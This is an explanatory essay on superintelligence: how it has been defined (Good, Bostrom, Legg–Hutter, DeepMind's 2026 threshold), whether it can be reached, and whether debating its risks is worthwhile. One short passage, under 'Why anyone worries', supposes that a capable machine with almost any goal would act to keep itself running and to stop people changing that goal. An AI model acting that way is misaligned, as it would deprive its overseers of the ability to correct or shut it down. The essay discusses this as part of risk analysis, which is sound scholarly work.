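# Superintelligence: whether it can be defined and reached, and whether debating its dangers is a waste of time

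## What the dispute is about and the terms it uses

A superintelligence is a hypothetical mind far more capable than people in almost every field. Most writers on the subject mean a computer system, which they call artificial superintelligence, or ASI. The idea is much older than any technology that might produce it, and for decades it was mainly philosophers, novelists and a few computer scientists who discussed it. Companies are now explicitly trying to build one. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 to co-found a firm called Safe Superintelligence, and in 2025 Meta set up a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Some AI researchers and Nobel laureates want governments to ban its development.

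People disagree about whether "superintelligence" has a usable meaning, whether anyone can build what it describes, and whether its dangers are worth debating in advance. These disagreements are easy to confuse, because someone who says "superintelligence is nonsense" may mean that the concept is meaningless, that the machine will never exist, or that there are better things to talk about.

### Good's machine and Bostrom's definition

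Discussions of superintelligence usually start with *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British statistician I. J. Good. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines, and runaway growth would follow. The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good also thought that people would never have to invent anything after it, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Müller's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) quotes the passage with that proviso, which some collections of Good's sayings leave out.

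The definition most people cite today comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) calls an intellect superintelligent if it "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Bostrom takes no position on how the intellect works or whether it has conscious experience (remarks reproduced in Erler and Müller, *AI as IA*, 2025). A machine without conscious experience would therefore qualify if it performed well enough.

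Good wrote "far surpass" and Bostrom "greatly exceeds", but neither gave a number for how much better than humans a superintelligence must be. It is also unclear which humans they meant. Bostrom's earlier paper, *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), used the best human brains as the comparison, and a 2026 definition from Google DeepMind sets a higher standard, large groups of experts. "Virtually all" is loose too. A diagram in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) shows an imaginary superintelligence that beats people in 17 of 20 fields, and Bostrom didn't specify whether 15 would be enough. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), which attacks Bostrom's argument, calls his definition "provocative but fuzzy". That seems fair. Bostrom himself offered the definition as tentative, and a rough one is good enough for some purposes, though useless for others.

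### General ability and single skills

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a lower bar than superintelligence and usually means a system about as capable as a typical person on most intellectual tasks. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, place it at the median human level and reserve "ASI" for a system with superhuman abilities across virtually everything people do. An AGI could fill in for an ordinary employee in most office jobs, while an ASI would outperform the specialists in all of them.

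*Human ≠ AGI* (2020) argues that "AGI" and "superintelligence" mean the same thing, because a truly general machine could already do everything Bostrom asks of a superintelligence. The argument has some merit, since software that reached the human level on its weakest task would probably be well past it on others. Genewein and colleagues also expect the first AGI to be superhuman at some tasks from the start, because current models already beat people at many. A system that is superhuman at some tasks and subhuman at others has an uneven ability profile, which makes it hard to place above or below humans on a single scale of intelligence.

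A machine can also beat every person alive at one kind of task and be useless for the rest. This is narrow superhuman performance, and it is decades old. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, though its victory gave no indication of how close a general superintelligence was. Google's later program AlphaZero surpassed people at chess, Go and shogi. Erler and Müller follow Bostrom in calling such programs "domain-specific" superintelligences. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* objects that this corrupts the word and prefers "savant", which it also applies to the pocket calculator.

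### Faster, more numerous, or better

Bostrom distinguishes three possible forms of superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading guide to his book, loosely compares them to the ways a baker can improve, by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better cakes.

Speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) repeats Bostrom's example of a simulated human brain running at ten thousand times the biological rate. It would read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, since four hours at that rate contain about four and a half years of thinking.

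A collective superintelligence is a group of lesser minds that, working together, far outperforms any thinking system that exists now. The research group AI Impacts, in *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, illustrates the mechanism with a large accounting firm, whose many employees can together do mental work faster than any one person could. Such a firm falls well short of Bostrom's standard. A million copies of one excellent researcher, sharing what each learned, would be a better candidate.

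Quality superintelligence is harder to picture. Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, quote Bostrom's description of it as "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". It is usually explained by comparing people with other animals. A chimpanzee that thought ten thousand times faster would still not understand a lease, and neither would ten thousand chimpanzees working together. A quality superintelligence would surpass people in roughly the way that people surpass chimpanzees.

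The forms suit different work. *Superintelligence 5* observes that ten people looking for one fact on the internet find it only a little sooner than one person does. One person running at ten times the speed would find it in a tenth of the time. Bostrom thinks any of the forms could eventually produce the others, so the differences matter less in the long run, but they still matter for the definition. In 1998 he denied that companies or the scientific community were superintelligences, partly because nobody can hold a conversation with "the scientific community". By 2014 he accepted that collectives could be superintelligences if they were good enough.

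### Four claims that people run together

"Superintelligence is possible" can mean that the idea makes sense, that the laws of physics allow it, that people will build it, or that they will build it soon. Each claim is stronger than the one before, and a person can accept one without accepting the next.

Some people reject the idea of machine superintelligence altogether. An essay on Oxford University Press's blog (2024) argues that attributing thought to a program is "simply a category mistake", and that no amount of computing power turns code into intelligence. If "intelligence" implies understanding, this is a serious philosophical position with a long history. It has less force against Bostrom's definition, which concerns only performance. The essay also acknowledges that faster and more complex computation carries dangers. A reader could agree with all of it and still expect a machine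 that outperforms people at everything, without calling it intelligent.

The argument that superintelligence is physically possible starts from the brain's limits. Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), lists several, including cell count, energy, signalling speed and memory, and notes that other systems could escape some or all of them. Bostrom calculates that a modern processor is about ten million times faster than a neuron, since it runs at roughly two billion cycles a second and neurons fire at most some 200 times a second. This comparison overstates the computer's advantage because brains do far more in parallel, and Trazzi and Yampolskiy warn that clock speed alone is a poor guide to performance.

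A different argument assumes that AGI is possible. Anyone who accepts this but denies that superintelligence is possible has to believe that machine ability is limited to somewhere close to the human level. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) explains that, for this to be true, every activity at which machines dominate people would have to be offset by another at which people dominate machines. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the limit for all possible machines were the level that human evolution happened to reach. This argument won't persuade people who doubt that AGI is possible, such as Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, who argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that nobody can perfectly model the human mind and brain. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that they show only a practical impossibility,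 given current mathematics.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi is the clearest example of someone who accepts that true AI is possible in principle but does not expect anyone to build it. In *Should we be afraid of AI?*, he writes that true AI is "not logically impossible, but it is utterly implausible", because "we have no idea how we might begin to engineer it". Floridi was writing in the mid-2010s, and that reason is much weaker now. Genewein and colleagues judge that the likely design of a human-level system is now more concrete than ever, though still uncertain. Supporters of a ban also accept that superintelligence is possible without accepting that it will be built, but for a different reason. They think people could build it, since otherwise there would be nothing to ban, and they are trying to make sure that nobody does.

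The remaining question is when superintelligence will be built. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build his machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, so his forecast was wrong, but that doesn't affect the other claims. In 1998, Bostrom argued for superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. He estimated the brain's computing power at between 10^14 and 10^17 operations a second and expected supercomputers to reach the higher figure by about 2024 at the latest. They reached it years earlier, but as he said himself, superhuman AI takes more than fast hardware. The forecasting group Sentinel now expects superhuman AI around 2028. If it doesn't arrive around then, that will be evidence against Sentinel's methods, but hardly any evidence that superhuman AI is physically impossible.

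### Why anyone worries

The worry that a superintelligence would be dangerous rests on a further idea, that great ability does not guarantee good aims. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) calls this the orthogonality thesis: more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. For example, a machine might be a superb planner whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on an island. Almost any goal would also give the machine a reason to keep itself running and to stop people from changing that goal.

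The thesis is about what could exist and leaves open how likely anyone is to build it. On an older view, which Müller traces to Kantian ethics, a more rational being would understand morality better and act on it. If that were true of machines, much of the worry would go away, but few people would want to rely on it.

### Three complaints about the debate

One complaint is that the debate is premature, and that work on the danger should wait until the technology is closer and people understand it better. Floridi says something like this when he tells his readers not to lose sleep over "some ultraintelligence". Another complaint is that the debate distracts from harms that AI already does. Floridi's newspaper column *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines* urges people to "focus on the real challenges". In it he agrees with Stephen Hawking's warning that full AI could end the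 human race, and adds that the same is true of the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse.

A harsher complaint is that talking about the dangers does damage, by frightening the public or provoking bad policy. In 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, gave its annual Luddite Award to the scientists and public figures who had raised the alarm about AI the year before. Floridi describes the award in *Ultraintelligent Machines* and quotes the foundation's president on the winners' "feverish hand-wringing". The award shows that the alarm annoyed people, but not that it hurt anyone.

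Critics often make all of these complaints together, but each depends on different facts. The charge of prematurity weakens with every sign that the technology is near. The charge of distraction depends on whether attention to one problem takes attention away from another, and it could be correct even if the distant danger were real. The charge of harm could hold even if the danger were both real and close, just as shouting "fire" in a crowded theatre can injure people whether or not there is a fire.

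### How the questions depend on each other

Forecasts of superintelligence need a definition, because two people who predict different dates may only be using different definitions. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* says more generally that not knowing what we mean by "intelligence" leaves every prediction uncertain. A law needs a definition too, because a court has to decide whether a particular system falls under it.

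Preparing for superintelligence often doesn't require a precise definition of it. Engineers can look for ways to control a very capable system before anyone agrees on when to call it superintelligent, just as a town can fund a fire brigade without knowing which house will burn or how hot. The threshold may even be the wrong thing to watch. *Human ≠ AGI* points out that an AI could be dangerous even if it surpassed people in only a few strategic fields, and *Don't Fear the Reaper* recommends judging risk by specific tasks, on which performance is easier to determine.

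Whether the debate is worthwhile depends only partly on whether superintelligence can be reached. Proof that nobody could ever build one would end most of the debate, but a low probability would not. Müller, who is no enthusiast for the subject, thinks discussion is justified even for people who find superintelligence very unlikely, because they may be wrong and the stakes are so high. That argument needs some limit, or it would justify worrying about any catastrophe that anyone can describe. The limit depends on how unlikely the catastrophe is and on whether work done now would help when the time came.

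## A formula for intelligence: the Legg–Hutter measure

The most exact attempt to improve on Good's and Bostrom's loose wording is a formula that gives any agent a single score for intelligence. An agent is anything that acts and receives information in return, such as a program, a rat or a person. The formula comes from Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist who works on the mathematics of ideal agents. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they compared definitions of intelligence, many of them by psychologists, and found common features. An intelligent individual interacts with its surroundings, has a goal, and copes with situations it could not have foreseen. They condensed this into the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

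The phrase leaves out reasoning, memory and language. Legg and Hutter treat these as possible causes of intelligence and count only the results, so a machine that succeeded by a method no human uses would get full credit. Likewise, understanding and consciousness affect the score only if they change what the agent achieves.

### Turning the phrase into a formula

The agent and its environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins, the best plan is to guess one head every time. If the coins are biased, a capable agent notices after some rounds and changes its guess. The reward replaces instructions because not every agent understands language, which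 is also why animal trainers use food. The rewards in any one environment add up to at most 1, so an agent's expected total there, written V, lies between 0 and 1.

The "wide range of environments" is every environment that a computer could simulate. There are infinitely many of them, so they cannot all count equally, and Legg and Hutter give more weight to the simpler ones. They measure simplicity by K, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes the environment. This quantity is the Kolmogorov complexity. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K, because a short loop can print it, while most irregular strings of that length have no description much shorter than themselves. Every extra bit of K halves an environment's weight, which makes the weight 2^(−K). The complete formula is:

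score(agent) = the sum, over all computable environments, of 2^(−K) × V

The preference for simplicity comes from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. A longer rule, a polynomial that Legg and Hutter write out, fits the same four numbers but gives 58. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, so they already reward people for using Occam's razor, and the formula extends that practice to machines. Simplicity is not the same as ease, however, because an enormously complicated environment could still give full reward whatever the agent did.

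Deep Blue does badly on this measure. Chess is one environment among infinitely many, its rules take a fairly long program to describe, and Deep Blue earns very little reward in other environments. Legg and Hutter show that a crude program that only keeps a table of which actions brought rewards would outscore it. The measure is therefore consistent with the usual distinction between narrow superhuman performance and general intelligence.

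### A worked example

Suppose there were only three environments, with K equal to 1, 2 and 3. Their weights would be 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Agent A is perfect in the first environment and useless in the others, while agent B is mediocre in the first and good in the other two.

| Environment | A's reward | B's reward | Weight | Weight after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
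| Second | 0 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Third | 0 | 0.8 | 0.125 | 0.5 |

A scores 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and B scores 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.5. They tie under the formula, though most people would call B more intelligent.

Swapping the complexities of the first and third environments, so that the first has K = 3 and the third has K = 1, lowers A's score to 0.125 and raises B's to 0.05 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.65. Both agents behave as before, and only the lengths of the programs that describe the environments have changed.

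### The choice of reference computer

Those lengths depend on which computer the programs are written for. On a machine with a built-in command for chess, a few bits would describe the whole game. The formula therefore needs a reference computer, but the idea of intelligence doesn't determine which one to use.

Mathematicians usually answer this worry by pointing out that any general-purpose computer can run another's programs through an interpreter, so switching computers changes K by at most the interpreter's length, whatever the environment. But K appears in an exponent, so even a small change in K can have a large effect. In the example, a change of two bits cut A's score to a quarter. A change of 20 bits could alter a weight by a factor of about a million, and real interpreters are usually much longer than that. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) raises the same problem for a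 related theory of prediction, whose guarantees still hold after a change of computer but with constants that may be very large.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), co-written by one of the measure's inventors, shows how much the score can depend on the choice of reference computer. Leike and Hutter describe a world in which one first move brings the agent full reward for ever and the other brings none. They then choose a reference computer that gives this world 99.9% of the total weight. Every agent now scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001 depending on its first move, whatever else it can do. With a similar construction, they find a computer on which an agent that does nothing scores almost the maximum. They conclude that the score is "entirely subjective".

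Leike and Hutter prove that no agent beats another in every environment. Wherever two agents first act differently, some possible environment rewards one of them forever after and punishes the other. Their ranking therefore always depends on how the environments are weighted, which varies with the choice of computer.

One reply is that these computers are contrived. Legg and Hutter anticipated the difficulty in 2007 and suggested allowing only simple reference computers. They expected that switching between two of these would barely change the ranking of highly capable agents. That is plausible, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a "natural" computer. Markus Müller (not the Müller who wrote on AI ethics) tried in 2010 to identify such machines by how easily computers simulate one another, but Leike and Hutter report that the calculation has no solution. Requiring a short interpreter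 between the chosen computer and a standard one doesn't solve the problem either, because somebody still has to pick the standard. A rigged computer may also need only a short interpreter. By Leike and Hutter's figures, such a computer with a tolerance of one in a thousand needs about ten extra bits to run an ordinary computer's programs.

Another reply is that people could agree on a reference computer. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes a minimal machine as a "Schelling point", a choice that people settle on because they expect others to do the same. Agreement would make scores comparable, but changing the reference computer, unlike changing a unit of length, can change which of two agents ranks higher.

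Genewein and colleagues mention the alternative of choosing a computer that favours the kinds of environment people care about. This would make the score more relevant but less neutral, and neutrality was much of its appeal.

These replies support broad comparisons better than fine ones. An agent that did well in nearly all fairly simple environments would probably score higher than Deep Blue unless the computer was rigged in Deep Blue's favor. When two agents have different strengths, as A and B do, the formula can't rank them until someone chooses the computer.

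### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

Legg and Hutter derived the measure from AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had described some years before the 2007 paper. AIXI starts by treating every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world it is in, and gives simpler hypotheses a higher probability. After each observation, it lowers the probability of the hypotheses that predicted something else. It then calculates the rewards each possible course of action would bring under each remaining hypothesis, and takes the action with the highest expected total.

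No agent can score higher than AIXI on the same reference computer, because AIXI maximises the weighted average that the formula calculates. But an agent built for one environment can beat AIXI there, since AIXI needs time to learn which environment it is in.

Nobody can build AIXI. Finding the shortest program for something means ruling out all the shorter ones, and some of those never stop running. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs will eventually stop. Even if K, the length of the shortest program, were available, no real machine could come close to considering every possible future under every hypothesis. Hutter designed a version called AIXItl that limits both the length of the programs it considers and the time it spends on each step. Other approximations exist, but Genewein and colleagues note that the brute-force ones need very rapidly growing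 amounts of computation for steady gains in intelligence.

AIXI's score is still useful as an upper limit. Leike and Hutter prove that ordinary programs can get as close to it as anyone likes. Their proof uses a program that stores AIXI's first several moves in a table and acts arbitrarily afterwards. In their version of the score, rewards in the distant future count for very little, so a program with a long enough table scores almost as well as AIXI. The proof shows that such a table exists but gives no practical way to fill it in.

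If we fix a reference computer and assume that a program could in principle reproduce any person's behaviour, then every person has a definite score below AIXI's, because no program reaches that ceiling. Programs can come as close to the ceiling as one likes, so for any given person, some program scores higher. Superintelligence is therefore a coherent idea on this definition, but the argument doesn't show whether anyone could find such a program or run it on a computer of reasonable size.

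The score may not match what people mean by intelligence. Legg and Hutter wondered whether a human would score very highly compared with some existing learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for handling information from human senses. The measure gives most weight to environments with very short programs, which may look nothing like an office or a laboratory. A modest program could conceivably outscore a person without being useful enough for people to call it a superintelligence.

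AIXI also has no correct hypothesis about a world that contains another AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI considers only computable environments, and such a world isn't computable. This limitation matters because real agents, including any future superintelligence, share a world with others like them.

### One number for many abilities

Another objection is that no single number can capture intelligence. Psychologists have argued about this for a century. Legg and Hutter recount that Louis Thurstone divided human intelligence into seven primary abilities and J. P. Guilford into 120. Charles Spearman, by contrast, observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, which suggests that a general ability contributes to all of them.

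Spearman's finding is the best justification for giving a person one score, but it applies to people. Machines' abilities are often uneven, so an average can hide almost everything of interest about them. A and B tie at 0.5 although one is helpless in two environments out of three. Someone choosing an agent for the third environment would want the separate rewards. The average is useful when someone needs a single ranking, for instance to track progress over time, which was one of Legg and Hutter's aims.

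Any average also needs weights, and not everyone accepts Legg and Hutter's. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. This objection has some force, because even if preferring simple explanations is a sound habit for an agent, it doesn't follow that success in simple worlds matters most. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) replaces the infinite sum with a finite list of tasks, each with its own weight. That score can be calculated, but someone has to choose the tasks and weights, the decision Legg and Hutter were trying to avoid.

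### Chollet's alternative: efficiency at learning

The measure also ignores how much computation an agent uses, as *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes. An enormous lookup table would score the same as a clever algorithm that gave the same answers. Legg and Hutter defend this by arguing that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not think it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller.

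In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet instead defined intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills, taking into account what a system already knew and how much practice it had. By this definition, a program that became superb at chess by playing millions of games has shown a lot of skill but not necessarily much intelligence. The two definitions overlap a little, because a slow learner loses rewards while it learns and so gets a lower Legg–Hutter score. But the Legg–Hutter formula doesn't lower an agent's score for knowledge that its designers built in.

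Chollet's definition led to a series of tests called ARC-AGI. The first two versions are coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples. ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the aim as well as the rules. People can solve all of them.

AI systems now do very well on the second and third versions. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning entry in that year's contest scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner. The entries had to run offline. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, which scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard using a freely available language model compressed to fit on four modest graphics chips.

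Results on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol improved once it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long sessions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reports that the newer model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserves its reasoning between moves. Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since scored 100% with a harness that preserves reasoning.

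By the tests' own measure of efficiency, the number of moves, the best systems already learn unfamiliar games faster than a typical person. This measure doesn't fully match Chollet's definition, which treats everything a model absorbed in training as practice. The tests are also of limited use for measuring superintelligence. Their designers set the difficulty by trying the games on people, so a perfect score can't distinguish a system slightly better than people from one vastly better.

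### From definition to test

The formula has no such ceiling, but it isn't a test. Legg and Hutter acknowledged this and compared their definition with the mathematical definition of a random sequence, under which no finite set of checks can confirm that a sequence is random. They suggested estimating an agent's score by trying it in a large sample of randomly generated environments. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) was an early attempt at a practical version.

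The closest thing to a working test comes from related research by Hernández-Orallo (2026), whose *Artificiality's First Exam* generates sequences for AI models to continue. One begins with Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Montenegro. The rule is "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy", so Albania comes next. The difficulty of a question depends on how many bits it takes to state the rule and how long a language model takes to carry it out. Including the running time makes the quantity computable, unlike K. The test settles the choice of reference computer by using the language model, which builds in human language and culture.

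Hernández-Orallo gave the test to twelve models and found that they did worse as the calculated difficulty rose (correlation −0.79). Fairly small models could verify questions that much stronger ones failed, and the verified difficulty extended about 190 bits beyond the strongest model in the group. A scale like this could keep rising after machines have passed people. But the test covers only one kind of problem, continuing a sequence. Legg and Hutter complained that an earlier version let the agent watch but never act, and this one has the same limitation.

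Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, takes from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap the idea that a definition of this kind can't be true or false, only more or less satisfactory, depending on how closely it resembles the everyday concept and how exact, fruitful and simple it is. Once someone has chosen a reference computer, the Legg–Hutter measure is about as exact as a definition can be, and it gives a coherent meaning to the idea of a machine more intelligent than people. It has been much less fruitful in practice, because nobody can calculate the score of a person or a current AI system, so nobody can use it to tell when a machine has become more intelligent than people. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, take from the measure the idea that intelligence is a continuum, but say they don't use the score literally. They set their own threshold for superintelligence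 by comparison with human performance.

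## A threshold set by human performance: Google DeepMind's 2026 definition

Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind require an ASI to be superhuman at virtually everything people do. They take this to mean, roughly, that it must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology and learning available in 2010. It must also take perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

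A group of 20,000 people would put in 200,000 years of work in total, and the machine would have one year to outperform them. Genewein and colleagues compare the group to a whole specialised research field or a large corporation.

### What each clause is for

The group is so large because an ASI could consist of millions of copies of a system, and today's language models already run as many copies at once. A million copies of a merely competent system might outperform one person by dividing up the work, and people would then argue about whether that was one mind or many. Genewein and colleagues avoid this argument by setting the threshold above anything a human group could do. They also let the human group be whatever size suits the task. Ten thousand novelists working together probably wouldn't write a better novel than the best of them could alone, so an ASI has to write better novels than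 the best novelist.

The definition specifies "well-coordinated" experts because real organisations waste a lot of effort, so a machine that beat a real company might only be better organised. "Reliably" excludes a lucky success. Ten years is long enough for a serious research programme. The speed requirement raises the threshold further, because Genewein and colleagues want ASI to be clearly more capable than today's individuals.

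The 2010 date also keeps the threshold from rising as people get better tools and textbooks. Without it, the threshold would rise fastest when AI was improving, because AI is one of the tools. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and giving it the task, so no machine would ever qualify. Fixing the tools at their 2010 level prevents this because the deep-learning systems from which current AI descends came later, and Genewein and colleagues don't think the group could build an ASI in its ten years.

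The drawback of a fixed date is that a machine could beat the imagined experts of 2010 while real people with newer tools kept up with it. Genewein and colleagues consider an alternative that avoids this, which they call "human obsolescence". On that definition, a system is superintelligent if it does virtually as well alone as with help from a large group of people. In chess, for example, the test would be whether a program and a grandmaster together play better than the program alone.

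They set this definition aside for two reasons. The first is that it could make the threshold much higher, because people might still add something useful to systems that already far outperform any unaided group. The second is an objection to the name more than to the test. "Obsolescence" is misleading because, even if people could contribute no more thinking, somebody would still have to use the machine to produce things that people find worthwhile.

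Nobody can hold the contest with the 2010 experts, so the best available evidence comes from problems that whole fields had failed to solve by then. AI systems have recently solved some such problems in mathematics, but a claim about virtually all tasks would need similar evidence from many other fields.

### Which tasks, which people, which tools

Any definition that compares machines with people has to specify the tasks, the people and the tools they may use. An earlier Google DeepMind paper, *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), shows how hard this is. It classifies AI systems as narrow or general and ranks how well they perform. The performance levels begin with "Emerging", which means about as good as an unskilled person. The next three are set at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and a system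 at the top level outperforms every human. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, reached the top level as a narrow system. A general system that reached it would be an ASI. In September 2023, the paper rated ChatGPT as general but only "Emerging".

By "skilled adults", Morris and colleagues mean adults who have the skill in question, so they would compare a machine's English essays only with those of people fluent in English. The 50th percentile of this group can be a higher standard than the median human, which Genewein and colleagues use to define AGI, though they treat the two as equivalent. Most people can't program, so the median human scores close to zero at programming, while the median programmer writes working software.

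The two papers also define superintelligence differently. A machine that could outperform every individual but not a well-run research field would be an ASI under Morris and colleagues' definition, but somewhere between AGI and ASI under Genewein and colleagues' definition.

Morris and colleagues count only non-physical tasks, and they don't settle which tasks or how many a system has to pass. They expect the share to be very high but below 100%, since people are also better at some tasks than others and still count as generally intelligent. Genewein and colleagues include "virtually all" domains of human activity but don't discuss progress in robotics, so it is unclear whether an ASI has to be able to do physical work such as mending a roof.

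Morris and colleagues thought that whether the people used for comparison should have tools might depend on the task. To judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, for example, they would prefer to compare it with a person whose car has modern driver assistance, because that is what it would replace.

Critics have found other gaps. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to the simple division into narrow and general and proposed five levels of generality. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that there is no set procedure for revising the levels or choosing the tests, so those decisions remain tied to the laboratory that wrote the levels. This is a potential conflict of interest when the laboratory also builds the systems being rated.

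*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without using the research on human intelligence testing. Google DeepMind's next framework does draw on psychology. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divide the mind into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning, attention and social cognition. They would give the same tests to the machine and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then report the share of people the machine beat on each faculty. The people and the machine would have the same tools, because otherwise a test of memory for historical events might compare a person's memory with a machine's ability to search the internet.

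The best result Burnell and colleagues discuss in detail is a score in the 99th percentile on all ten faculties. This falls well short of superintelligence, because a sample of ordinary adults may not contain a single leading scientist. The researchers acknowledge that no practical sample is likely to cover the full range of human ability.

| Definition | Tasks | People | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
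| Morris and colleagues, top general level | A wide range of non-physical tasks | Every individual | Undecided |
| Burnell and colleagues, 99th-percentile profile | Ten mental faculties | Nearly all of a sample of adults with secondary education | The same for people and machine |
| Genewein and colleagues, ASI | Virtually all human activity | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts | Those of 2010 |

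### Abilities that don't lie on one line

All these thresholds assume that it makes sense to call a machine more capable than people overall. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) doubt that minds can be ranked this way. They call an intelligence "familiar" if it works much as ours does and "strange" if its strengths and weaknesses form a pattern unlike ours. A strange intelligence might combine superhuman insight with mistakes that hardly any person would make, even within one subject. They argue that such mistakes don't prove it is stupid, just as being fooled by optical illusions doesn't prove that people are stupid.

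Chilson and Schwitzgebel's own idea of general intelligence is close to Legg and Hutter's, but they argue that any weighting of goals and environments that turned it into a single scale would be arbitrary. One reasonable weighting might give a system a score of 3.56, and an equally reasonable one might give a very different score. Using human abilities as the standard doesn't remove the problem. People can't sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and a list of tasks that people care about tends to leave out what people are bad at. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would abandon the progression from narrow AI to AGI to superintelligence.

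A small example shows how much of the definition survives. The scores below are invented, and higher is better.

| Ability | Person | Machine | Later machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 50 | 95 | 97 |
| Programming | 40 | 90 | 95 |
| Planning | 60 | 65 | 80 |
| Understanding people | 70 | 75 | 85 |
| Understanding images | 80 | 35 | 82 |

With equal weights, the first machine averages 72 and the person 60. But if images count for half the total and the other abilities for an eighth each, the person scores higher, 67.5 to 58.1. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right about this pair, because the scores alone don't determine which is more intelligent.

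Counting wins doesn't help much either, because the result depends on how we divide up the abilities. The machine wins at four abilities out of five, which some people might call "virtually all". But if we split the understanding of images into reading charts, recognising faces, judging distances and following movement, and the machine is poor at each, the same machine wins at only four out of eight.

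The later machine is ahead in every row, so it is ahead overall whatever the weights. Its lead on images is small, and dividing that row more finely might reveal a visual skill at which the person is still better. The word "virtually" allows for a few such exceptions, and some are unavoidable. For example, people can already play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine can play it better.

The objection therefore weakens the idea of "human-level" AI more than that of superintelligence. Calling an uneven machine "as intelligent as a person" requires weighing its strengths against its weaknesses, and there is no agreed way to do that. A machine that is better than people at everything needs no such weighing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel don't call such a machine inconceivable, but they think it is much less likely than an uneven one, because people will probably keep some advantages as long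 as machines are built differently from brains.

That is a prediction about technology, and it may be wrong. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, also expect AI to remain uneven, but they allow that a sufficiently advanced system might learn to remove its own weaknesses. For each task, they divide the gap between a model's score and the human average by the standard deviation of the human scores. They then measure unevenness by the spread of these results across tasks, which they call the jaggedness index. The older model Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below it on a set of visual puzzles. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, was 2.29 above and 0.47 above, so the index fell from 1.50 to 0.91. Two tasks are too few to establish a trend, but the example shows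 that a weakness can shrink quickly from one model to the next.

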